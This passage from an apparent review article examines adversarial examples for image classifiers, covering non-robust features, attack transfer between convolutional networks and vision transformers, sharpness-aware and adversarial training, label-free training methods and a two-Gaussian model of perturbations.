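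Crawford and colleagues later avoided this problem by using Nakkiran's loss with random targets, so that neither the visible shape nor any strengthened pattern of the true class predicts the label. A network trained on these images reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 62.0% after training on the usual random-target set. Their shifted-label version gave 7.8%, compared with 33.4%. A network therefore learns almost nothing from attacks that do not transfer, even when no competing pattern predicts the label.

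Engstrom and colleagues welcomed Nakkiran's result. They distinguished two possibilities. In the first, a network gives weight to directions that are useless for classifying images, and attacks exploit this. In the second, attacks reverse useful features. Engstrom and colleagues had meant to show only that the second kind of attack exists, which implies that fixing the flaws in networks would not remove all adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images neither transfer to other networks nor teach useful features, as one would expect if such features cause both transfer and learning. When they added Nakkiran's images to their own plot of transfer against learning from the shifted-label set, the new point fell on the trend line.

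One argument by Ilyas et al. fits Nakkiran's results less well. They had written that if PGD leaked only small amounts of non-robust features into the images, a new network trained on them would still mainly follow the visible class. Networks trained in Nakkiran's ordinary ℓ∞ replication did this, though those in their own experiment did not. By their criterion, ℓ∞ attacks of this size may add only a modest amount of useful non-robust information. These attacks also transferred less often than the ℓ2 attacks (52.1% compared with 82.5%).

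### Fragility without fragile patterns in the data

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition based on the data alone. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and starts out all black (every pixel −1) or all white (every pixel +1). He then adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and mislabels a tenth of the images. Average brightness separates black from white perfectly, even if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9.

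A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after a single pass through the training data. But once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

The wrong labels are responsible. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel, but if one is mislabelled, the network can fit both only if its prediction changes somewhere between them. With about a thousand wrong labels to memorise, its output has to change steeply in many places. The pixel noise is also essential, because without it the network couldn't tell the mislabelled images from the others.

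Tanay and Griffin had attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, and this dataset provides a clean case of that. How much this case explains about transfer is less clear. The noise is random, so two networks that memorise separate samples have no common fragile pattern to learn, and their flaws would probably differ. Nakkiran did not report whether attacks on one such network fool another.

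Engstrom and colleagues accept that the example shows overfitting can cause fragility. They add that it also supports a role for the dataset, because networks trained on these images do not become fragile without the wrong labels or the overfitting.

### Sorting attacks with retrained copies

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of attack exist, but not how often ordinary PGD finds each kind. Crawford and colleagues estimated this with their measure based on four retrained copies of the attacked network. Write $\tilde f$ for the copies' average output. If an attack changes $x$ into $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and moves it from class $y$ to class $t$, their score is

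$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y,t}},\qquad \rho_{y,t}=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x_1),\,\tilde f(x_2)\big)\big].$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The denominator $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the outputs for ordinary images $x_1$ of class $y$ and $x_2$ of class $t$. It corrects for how confident the copies are in general. A score of 1 therefore means the effect is as large as that of a real image of the other class, and a score near 0 indicates a flaw specific to a single network.

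The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10, the loosest of the three reported cut-offs. All the attacks are targeted ℓ∞ attacks with 100 steps.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Standard training on the robust set | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
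| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

With standard training, flaws account for almost two thirds of successful attacks at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. The other attacks in each cell changed the copies' outputs by more than the cut-off, so Crawford and colleagues count them as altering features to some degree. They see the two kinds as ends of a continuum, and the shares depend on the cut-off. At 1/255, for example, only 23.1% of attacks scored below 0.01.

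The falling share is a little misleading, because many more attacks succeed at larger budgets. The network's accuracy was 94.1% on ordinary images, 66.5% at 1/255 and 3.7% at 3/255. So an attack of 1/255 causes new errors on roughly 28 images in 100, about 18 of them through flaws. At 3/255 it causes new errors on about 90 in 100, about 36 of them through flaws. The number of errors caused by flaws therefore rises before falling almost to zero.

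The flaws that do not transfer remain in the network even when PGD no longer finds them. Nakkiran's attack, which also used a budget of 8/255, found such flaws for almost every image. Crawford and colleagues suggest that useful features shape the loss most strongly during training, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to change those features once the budget is large enough. This is consistent with ordinary attacks often transferring, even though attacks that do not transfer exist.

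Still, a high score does not mean that an attack will transfer in the usual sense. Almost every attack scored above 0.10 at 8/255, but in Nakkiran's test at that budget, only 52.1% made a new network predict the intended class. The tests used different networks and numbers of steps, but they also measure different things. The score rises whenever the copies' outputs change, even if the copies only become less certain of the original class. An attack may therefore raise the score by removing some evidence for "dog" without adding much for "ship".

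In adversarially trained networks, both kinds of attack became common only at larger perturbations. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training both protects against flaws and leads networks to more robust features. They also conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged in networks trained on the robust set, because more than 90% of successful attacks on those networks at 8/255 scored above the cut-off.

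### Flaws and sharp minima

If the two kinds of attack really differ, a change in training might remove one and leave the other. Crawford and colleagues found such a case in sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights $w$ that keep the loss low even when someone changes them slightly:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le r}L(w+u,\,x,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $u$ is a small change to the weights and $r$ limits its size. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but the worst-case change is to the weights instead of the image. Other researchers had found that this method gives some robustness to very small attacks and had suggested that it leads networks to learn more robust features.

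The measure points to a different reason. Sharpness-aware training cut the share of flaws at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, while accuracy under that attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1% (see table). The drop in flaws was proportionally larger on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

Crawford and colleagues then estimated how large a perturbation must be to change the features a network relies on. They followed the retrained copies' gradients, rather than the attacked network's own, until the attacked network made a mistake. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 0.38 after standard training, 0.38 after sharpness-aware training and 1.61 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training had therefore removed many flaws without making the features more robust.

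Plots of the loss around individual attacked images agree with this. Images that exploited a flaw sat in narrow dips, where a small random change sharply raised the loss for the target class, while images with altered features sat in wider dips, much like those around ordinary photographs.

The narrow dips would also explain why random crops, flips and colour changes undo most non-transferring attacks but few ordinary ones. In that test, Crawford and colleagues used Nakkiran's loss with a budget of 16/255, and the attacked network returned to the correct label in 86% of cases.

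### Is the measure circular?

The measure is itself a form of transfer, so the measured shares are not evidence that attacks transfer *because* they alter features of the data.

The test with random crops and flips avoids this problem because it uses only the attacked network. Training makes a network less sensitive to crops and flips of ordinary photographs. If an attack adds the kind of pattern found in photographs, it should survive these changes too, and the ordinary attacks did. But the comparison is not perfectly fair, because Nakkiran's loss has to meet conditions on eleven networks in his own experiment and five in this one, whereas PGD can use its whole budget to make one network confident. Attacks that meet several conditions at once may end up closer to the decision boundary, where even a small change can undo them. Comparing attacks that give the network equal confidence would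 show how much of the 86% is due to this difference.

The label-carrying results are also partly independent of the definition. Under the score's definition, a new network could still learn from images that do not affect the copies, but training on them gave 11.3% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks. The link between transfer and usable information is therefore an experimental finding. However, this comparison covers only two extremes and does not validate the score for the many attacks in between.

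The larger difficulty is that the attacked network and its copies have the same architecture, training method and data, and differ only in their random starting weights. Suppose every ResNet-50 responds to some odd pattern because of how its layers are built. An attack that uses this pattern would fool all four copies and receive a high score, although the cause is the architecture and not the data. Training another ResNet-50 on the attacked images might not expose the error, since it would respond to the same pattern. Crawford and colleagues concede that their assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where results vary a lot between training runs. But for transfer across architectures, the case that matters is the opposite one, in which the copies agree too well because they have the same design.

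## Measurements of attack transfer across architectures and training methods

If label carrying and attack transfer both come from shared non-robust features, an architecture that learns a lot from one network's attacked images should also be easy to fool with that network's attacks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on five architectures. They trained each one on the shifted-label set from a standard ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also counted how often attacks computed on the ResNet-50 fooled standard networks of the same architectures trained on ordinary images.

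The attacks succeeded more often against the architectures that had learned more from the shifted-label set. At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting a success only when the target network predicted the chosen class, and found the same trend. The targeted version is the better test because a perturbation that merely disturbs a network will cause errors, but seldom the specific error the attacker chose.

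### What five points can show

Five architectures are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Ilyas and colleagues do not give a correlation coefficient, but even an observed correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.99. The architectures are also not a random sample, since designers borrow from each other.

A trend could also have other causes. Suppose the source and the target are both linear classifiers, and let $\theta$ be the angle between their weight vectors. An ℓ2 attack of size $\varepsilon$ on the source moves the image along the source's weights, which brings it closer to the target's decision boundary by $\varepsilon\cos\theta$. The attack therefore fools the target if

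$$\varepsilon\cos\theta \;>\; d_t ,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the image to the target's boundary. Reliance on the same features makes $\cos\theta$ larger. But $d_t$ depends on the target alone, and if it is small, attacks from almost any source will work. If the more fragile architectures also happen to train better on unusual data, the trend would appear even if they had nothing special in common with the ResNet-50.

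Similar design could also produce the trend. An architecture built like a ResNet-50 might have the same quirks, and so share its errors and learn easily from images attacked to fool the ResNet-50. A third possibility is that high transfer reflects a general similarity between two classifiers rather than particular fragile patterns. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of different models are close in arbitrary directions, not only in the directions of attacks, although shared patterns could explain why the boundaries are close.

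Repeating the comparison with several source networks would help to separate these explanations. The ranking of architectures should stay much the same across sources if some are more fragile than others, but change if it depends on the particular features they share with the source. For now, Nakkiran's attack is better evidence of the link than the comparison of five architectures, because it neither transferred nor carried labels, and he used the same architecture throughout.

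### Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), an early large comparison, tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks and reports that attacks sometimes transfer better in one direction than the other. Attacks on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, often fooled Inception-v2, but attacks on Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG. In the linear formula, $\cos\theta$ is the same in both directions, so two networks can share features and still show this asymmetry if one is more fragile than the other. But a difference in the targets' fragility cannot explain why VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources overall for every attack tried.

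More recent studies include vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use self-attention to relate them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked a standard ResNet-50 and tested the attacked images on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, and on two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They used 500 photographs that every network classified correctly before the attack. Besides PGD, they tried attacks designed to transfer. The most successful was OPS, which transforms the input while computing the attack.

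| Attack on a standard ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted, 4/255 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| PGD, untargeted, 16/255 | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| OPS, untargeted, 4/255 | 21.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| OPS, untargeted, 16/255 | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| PGD, targeted, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS, targeted, 16/255 | 20.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |

The PGD figures are surprisingly low, given how often people describe transfer as a general property of adversarial examples. In Nakkiran's experiment, more than half of the PGD attacks transferred from one ResNet-18 to another, but both networks had the same design and the images came from CIFAR-10. Plain PGD hardly transfers at all from a ResNet-50 to these newer ImageNet networks, even though it fools the ResNet-50 every time. OPS shows that some perturbations within the same budget fool all four networks, but PGD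 doesn't search for them because it optimizes only against the ResNet-50.

Transfer also depends on the source network, so a single number can't describe transfer between two families. When Wang and colleagues computed OPS on the ConvNeXt-B instead, it fooled the other three standard networks 95.5% of the time on average, compared with 71.9% when computed on the ResNet-50.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared the two families more systematically in *Defense That Attacks*. They computed untargeted attacks on three small convolutional networks and one small vision transformer, then tested the attacks on eight larger networks, seven of them convolutional. Each network came in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The attack, called MIG, averages gradients over copies of the image that range from black to full brightness, and each step also builds on the previous ones. The perturbation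 budget was 16/255.

Awad and colleagues report how much accuracy the targets kept, so a lower number means stronger transfer. The table shows averages of their results for individual pairs.

| Source → target | Both standard | Robust source, standard target | Standard source, robust target | Both robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional → transformer | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
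| Transformer → convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| Transformer → transformer | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |

Without an attack, the standard convolutional targets averaged 77.5% and the standard transformer 83.8%. The robust versions start lower, at 63.8% and 68.2%. Each figure in the last row comes from a single pair of networks, so it deserves less weight than the others. (The article's text gives 11.95% for the last of them, but only the 6.9% in its full results fits its overall average.)

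Among standard networks, attacks transfer better within a family than between families. An attack made using DenseNet-121 reduced the larger DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, but ViT-B's only to 53.1%. This fits the idea that architecture influences which fragile patterns a network learns, but it fits equally well with the idea that similar designs have similar quirks. Attacks made using convolutional networks still lowered the standard transformer's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, so the two families share at least some of the vulnerability.

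### One image, different mistakes

Most of these figures count any misclassification as a successful attack, even if two networks give the same image different wrong labels. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Waseda and colleagues, which showed that a transferred example may cause different misclassifications in different models.

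The OPS results suggest the same. At 16/255, the untargeted attack fooled the other networks 71.9% of the time on average. The targeted attack produced the chosen class every time on the ResNet-50, but only 11.7% of the time on the others. The comparison is imperfect because causing a specific error is harder than causing any error.

Two networks may share features even when an attack causes them to make different mistakes. The attack may weaken the evidence for the correct class, so that each network predicts the class it had ranked second. The networks may also respond to the same pattern but associate it with different classes, which is possible in ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are similar animals. Still, the transfer of an untargeted attack is only weak evidence that two networks use a pattern in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues found 84.6% agreement on MNIST, where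 there are only nine wrong answers, but this result may not carry over to photographs.

### Classifiers with hand-designed features

If attacks alter patterns in the data, they might also affect classifiers that do not learn their features. Hsain and colleagues tested this with the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a method of describing images that predates modern neural networks. HOG converts an image to grey, divides it into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of a few directions within each cell. The "gradients" are differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of a network's loss. An ordinary classifier then uses these records to classify the image.

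Hsain and colleagues used PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to compute attacks on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. FGSM takes one step of the full budget, while PGD takes many small ones. The four classifiers in the table all use the same HOG settings. A support vector machine (SVM) is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between classes, and the kernel version allows that boundary to curve.

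| Classifier | Cross-validated, no attack | Training images, no attack | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 13.9% | 25.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 17.7% | 27.2% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 13.2% | 25.8% |

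Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features offer no protection and that adversarial vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they attacked the same images they had used to train the classifiers. The kernel SVM classifies 74.3% of these images correctly, but only 33.4% in cross-validation, which tests a classifier on images left out of its training, so it has memorised a great deal. Any change that stops it from recognising memorised images would lower its accuracy to about 33%. FGSM at 4/255 lowers it to 31.0%, so the attack may have done little more than prevent that recognition.

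The linear SVM is more informative, because it does about equally well on training images and on new ones. Its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 27.4%, which memorisation cannot explain. Memorisation also cannot explain the FGSM results at 8/255, which are not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

There is still no comparison with random noise. HOG measures differences between neighbouring pixels, so noise of the same size might do much of the damage without containing any pattern that a network learned. The size of the changes is also somewhat doubtful. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and attacked images at 8/255, but changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels should keep the similarity above 0.99 for an image of ordinary brightness.

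FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD for every classifier and setting. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD fits too closely to the network it attacks, and they describe the result as the reverse of what happens between neural networks. But FGSM was also stronger in their own neural comparison, where AlexNet's accuracy fell from 90% to about 77% under FGSM and to about 83% under PGD. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already found that the attacks that fooled their source model most reliably transferred less well, and suggested an inverse relationship between the two. Noise might also contribute, since FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full budget, while PGD usually changes many of them by less.

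### Slightly robust source networks

For an attack to transfer, the attacker wants a source network that responds only to patterns other networks also use. Adversarial training with a tiny budget seems to bring a network closer to this. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size, from 0 (standard training) to 5. They computed targeted attacks on each network for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a different, randomly assigned target class. The attacks had a budget of 16/255 and used 300 steps of a method designed for transfer.

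The table shows how often other networks predicted the target class. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with short descriptions, without ImageNet's labels.

| Budget in the source's training (ℓ2) | Average of eight convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Transfer to convolutional networks peaked at a training budget of 0.1. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this budget changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of one of the 255 brightness levels. Transfer to the transformers peaked at a larger budget, then declined. Because each attack targets one class out of 1,000, general damage to the image cannot explain the success rates.

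Springer and colleagues then tested whether the attacks alter many features or just a few. They changed one photograph until its representation in the source network resembled that of a second photograph, then checked whether the two photographs also had similar representations in other networks. With a standard source, they mostly did not. In a second version of ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity between the two representations was 0.28 with a standard source, 0.50 with a source trained at 0.1, and 0.32 with one trained at 5. In ViT, the similarities were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09.

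They conclude that standard networks, even ones with similar designs, do not necessarily share many features, and that attacks transfer between them because of a slight overlap in features or a few very vulnerable features. In contrast, a slightly robust network has features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested.

This modifies the account of Ilyas and colleagues more than it contradicts it. A feature that survives a change of a tenth of a level can still fail completely at 16 levels, so the features that transfer best are still non-robust to the attacks that exploit them. The slightly robust network has lost the most fragile features, which appear to differ most from one network to another. Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest successful attacks on a standard network mostly exploited flaws specific to that network. Training against tiny attacks may well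 remove those flaws, so that the attacker's gradient points towards patterns that networks share. Springer and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

The paper also proposes a natural explanation for the decline at higher budgets. A very robust network ignores many of the fragile patterns that standard networks use, so changing them does not help an attack on it.

### When robust sources help

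Awad and colleagues drew a more alarming conclusion, that adversarial training in general makes networks better sources of attacks. Over all pairs in their study, attacks from standard sources left standard targets with 32.9% accuracy, and attacks from robust sources left them with 26.6%. Robust targets kept 48.1% against standard sources but only 13.2% against robust ones. The 13.2% is partly due to robust targets being less accurate before any attack. Attacks from robust sources lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by about the same amount, 51 or 52 percentage points. Robust targets resisted attacks from standard sources much better, losing just 16 points.

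Wang and colleagues obtained a very different result with PGD at 4/255. Attacks on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. They take this as evidence that a shared architecture does not guarantee transfer. Compared with the other studies, this result also makes robust models look nearly useless as sources of transferable attacks.

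The budget accounts for much of the difference. At 4/255, PGD fooled the robust ResNet-50 only 32.2% of the time, so most of these attacks failed even on the model used to create them. Springer and colleagues and Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255. When Wang and colleagues also used 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled the four standard networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for PGD on a standard ResNet-50. The two source models differ in architecture as well as training, so not all of that gap comes from robustness.

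The 5.6% success rate is twice that of a standard ResNet-50, which fooled standard networks of other designs 2.8% of the time under the same attack and budget. The order reverses with OPS, where the robust ResNet-50 fooled its standard counterpart 2.2% of the time and the standard ResNet-50 averaged 14.3% against other designs. Robust sources therefore have no consistent advantage at small budgets.

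The networks also differ in robustness. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of only 2/255. Direct PGD at 4/255 cut the accuracy of their robust ResNet-50 from 60.6% to 13.2%, a loss of more than three quarters of the images it had classified correctly. The robust ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues lost less than a third of its correctly classified images, though it was tested on photographs that were easy for all the networks. Measurements by Springer and colleagues suggest that the more robust of the two should be the poorer source for attacks on standard networks.

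Their results also predict which targets attacks should improve most against. A change of 2/255 to every value of a 224-pixel photograph has an ℓ2 size of about 3. That is well above the best training budget for attacking convolutional networks and closer to the best one for attacking transformers. Awad and colleagues found this pattern with convolutional sources. Adversarially training the source made attacks lower the accuracy of standard convolutional targets by 5 more points and that of the standard transformer by almost 18 more.

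In the linear formula, adversarial training of the source first raises $\cos\theta$ by removing features specific to the source, and later lowers it by removing features that standard targets still use. The budget $\varepsilon$ determines whether the attack reaches the target's boundary. Robust targets have a large $d_t$, which helps explain why attacks transfer worst from standard to robust networks in all of these studies.

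Wang and colleagues warn that a high success rate for untargeted attacks at 16/255 may reflect damage to the image rather than a weakness the networks share. PGD's success rate of only 6.2% in their own tests shows that a change of this size doesn't always do much damage. But attacks on robust networks tend to produce more orderly changes. Awad and colleagues found that their robust DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. They attribute transfer from robust sources to such visible features. If they are right, this kind of transfer is weak evidence about the imperceptible patterns in the label-carrying experiments, even if the features involved count as non-robust at 16/255.

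Robust networks share weaknesses with each other at small budgets. At 4/255, PGD attacks transferred between four robust architectures succeeded only 5.8% of the time, but these networks are hard to fool even with direct attacks. The transferred attacks were 10% to 32% as successful as direct attacks on the same target, compared with about 1% for the attack from the standard to the robust ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues also compared which pixels each network is sensitive to, and in which direction. These sensitivity maps were consistently similar among robust networks and almost unrelated among standard ones.

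### Training without labels

All the networks in these comparisons except CLIP learned from labelled images. To find out whether non-robust features are also useful under other kinds of training, Li and colleagues used three methods that need no labels:

- Contrastive training makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image. The network learns to give versions of the same image similar representations and versions of different images dissimilar ones.
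- Masked-image training hides parts of each image, and the network learns to fill them in from the rest.
- Diffusion training adds random noise to each image, and the network learns to remove it.

Li and colleagues then froze the trained network and trained a linear classifier on its internal representation. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images measures how much the representation reveals about the classes.

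They applied each method to the original images and to images rebuilt to contain only robust or only non-robust features. Write $A_{\text{rebuilt}}$ for the accuracy after training with a given method on the rebuilt images, and $A_{\text{original}}$ for the accuracy after training with the same method on the originals. The relative usefulness of the features under that method is

$$\frac{A_{\text{rebuilt}}}{A_{\text{original}}} .$$

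Dividing by accuracy on the original images prevents a method that performs poorly on all images from distorting the comparison. Their overall score for a kind of feature is its lowest relative usefulness across four methods, which are these three and ordinary training with labels.

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.645 under training with labels, but only 0.141 under diffusion training and 0.074 under contrastive training. Robust features stayed above 0.67 throughout. Li and colleagues give the overall score for non-robust features as 0.134, which is inconsistent with the 0.074 figure.

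Attacks followed the same pattern. They transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 when the networks were trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. Li and colleagues infer that training method affects transfer much more than architecture does.

Researchers also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after they were trained on images rebuilt from random noise to contain these features. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10%.

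| Source of the non-robust features | Trained with labels | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Features from each method worked best under the same method, though for masked images the lead was tiny.

### Shortcuts or real features?

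Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method and "not real features". They argue that truly useful features should work under many kinds of training. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to the training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class.

The comparison with a backdoor is weak because ordinary photographs do not contain a backdoor mark, so a network that has learned only the mark cannot classify them. Networks trained on the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues can classify ordinary photographs, so the photographs must contain those features, and the features must correlate with the correct classes. The original definition of "useful" requires only this correlation and includes no condition on the training method.

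A low score under the new definition may also have a simpler cause. A rebuilt image might look like a truck but have the faint patterns and the label of a frog. Training with labels pushes a network to pick up the faint patterns, because nothing else in the image predicts "frog". Contrastive training never uses the label. It trains a network to tell this image apart from others, which is far easier to do using the visible truck. Diffusion training may hide the faint patterns under much stronger noise. The linear classifier added afterwards does learn from the labels, but Li and colleagues trained it on the same rebuilt images, so it had to predict "frog" from a representation that mostly describes a truck. In the robust images, the visible content agrees with the label, so any method that captures visible content will do well.

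On this reading, the experiment measures whether a method keeps faint patterns when training doesn't reward keeping them, and those patterns may still predict the class well. The scores are still not negligible. For example, if a contrastive network reaches 80% accuracy after training on the original CIFAR-10 images, its relative usefulness of 0.433 for non-robust features amounts to about 35% accuracy, well above guessing.

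The poor transfer of attacks between training methods is harder to answer because it involves no rebuilt images. It suggests that the data contain many fragile patterns and that the training method affects which ones a network learns. Two networks trained on the same photographs can then have different weaknesses because only one was trained with labels. This limits how much of transfer the data alone can explain.

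The limit is firmer for some attacks than for others. When Li and colleagues computed attacks on the full contrastive loss, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they left out the random crops, the recolouring and an extra layer used in contrastive training, it fell to 59.8%. Attacks that only pushed an image's representation away from its starting point lowered it to 33.2%. Li and colleagues therefore accept that the distinction between training methods is not absolute. Results for CLIP, which learned from captions, also suggest this. Attacks computed on a standard ResNet-50 almost never made CLIP give the target class, but attacks computed on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 succeeded in more than a quarter of cases, despite the differences in architecture, training method and labels.

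## Mathematical models of how perturbations carry labels

The experiments so far could detect useful patterns in photographs only through trained networks. In a simple enough mathematical model, one can write the patterns down and calculate how an attack changes them and what a new classifier learns from the result.

### The two-Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose members form Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds:

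$$y=\pm1\ \text{with equal probability},\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_*,\,\Sigma_*).$$

Class $+1$ is centred at $\mu_*$ and class $-1$ at $-\mu_*$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how widely each class spreads in each direction. Standard training picks the $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that make the data most likely, which with enough data are the true values. The resulting classifier outputs the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it is linear with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

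In a two-coordinate example, the class centres are at $\pm(1,\,0.3)$ and the variances are 1 and 0.01. Dividing each mean by its variance gives weights of $(1,\,30)$, so the average score for class $+1$ is $1\times1+30\times0.3=10$. If an attacker lowers the second coordinate by 0.6, the average score falls by 18, to −8. The second coordinate predicts the class very well, because its mean is three standard deviations from zero, but a small change reverses it. The fragility comes from a single strong clue that varies very little, rather than from adding up thousands of weak clues as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues.

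The attacker measures a change $v$ by its ordinary length. Its effect on the classifier depends on its length relative to the spread of the data, $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, known as the Mahalanobis distance. A step of 0.6 along the first coordinate has length 0.6 in both measures, but the same step along the second coordinate has a Mahalanobis length of 6.

The first theorem expresses vulnerability as this mismatch. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a penalty for larger changes, weighted by a constant $C$. The attack then raises the loss, up to a constant factor, by

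$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d ,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $I$ is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, the rise is smallest when every direction has the same variance, so that the two distances agree up to scale. With $C=200$, the variances of 1 and 0.01 give a rise of 3.01, while two equal variances with the same total give only 0.04.

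The formula doesn't contain $\mu_*$. The loss in this theorem measures how atypical a point is of its own class, not how often the classifier misclassifies it. If both classes had the same mean in the second coordinate, the formula would still give 3.01, although the classifier would ignore that coordinate. As in Goh's formula, low variance makes a direction fragile but doesn't make it useful.

### What adversarial training changes in the model

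The second theorem concerns adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget. The learned mean is still the true one, but for small enough budgets the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}\,,$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. To prove it, Ilyas and colleagues slightly relaxed the problem. Their attacker stretches the data away from each class centre by a fixed factor in each direction, and only the average squared size of the change has to stay within the budget. The difference from the original problem vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. $\Sigma_r$ is then the covariance of the stretched data. The attacker stretches low-variance directions most, so the classifier learns to treat them as noisy and gives them less weight.

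In the two-coordinate example, $\lambda=10$ corresponds to a training budget of about 0.29. The attacker multiplies deviations along the first coordinate by 1.09 and along the second by 3.7.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned variances | 1 and 0.01 | 1.19 and 0.137 |
| Weights | (1, 30) | (0.84, 2.19) |
| Average score for class +1 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Same, second coordinate lowered by 0.6 | −8 | 0.18 |
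| Accuracy without an attack | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy after moving the second coordinate by 0.6 | 0.6% | 58% |
| Angle between the weights and $\mu_*$ | 71° | 52° |

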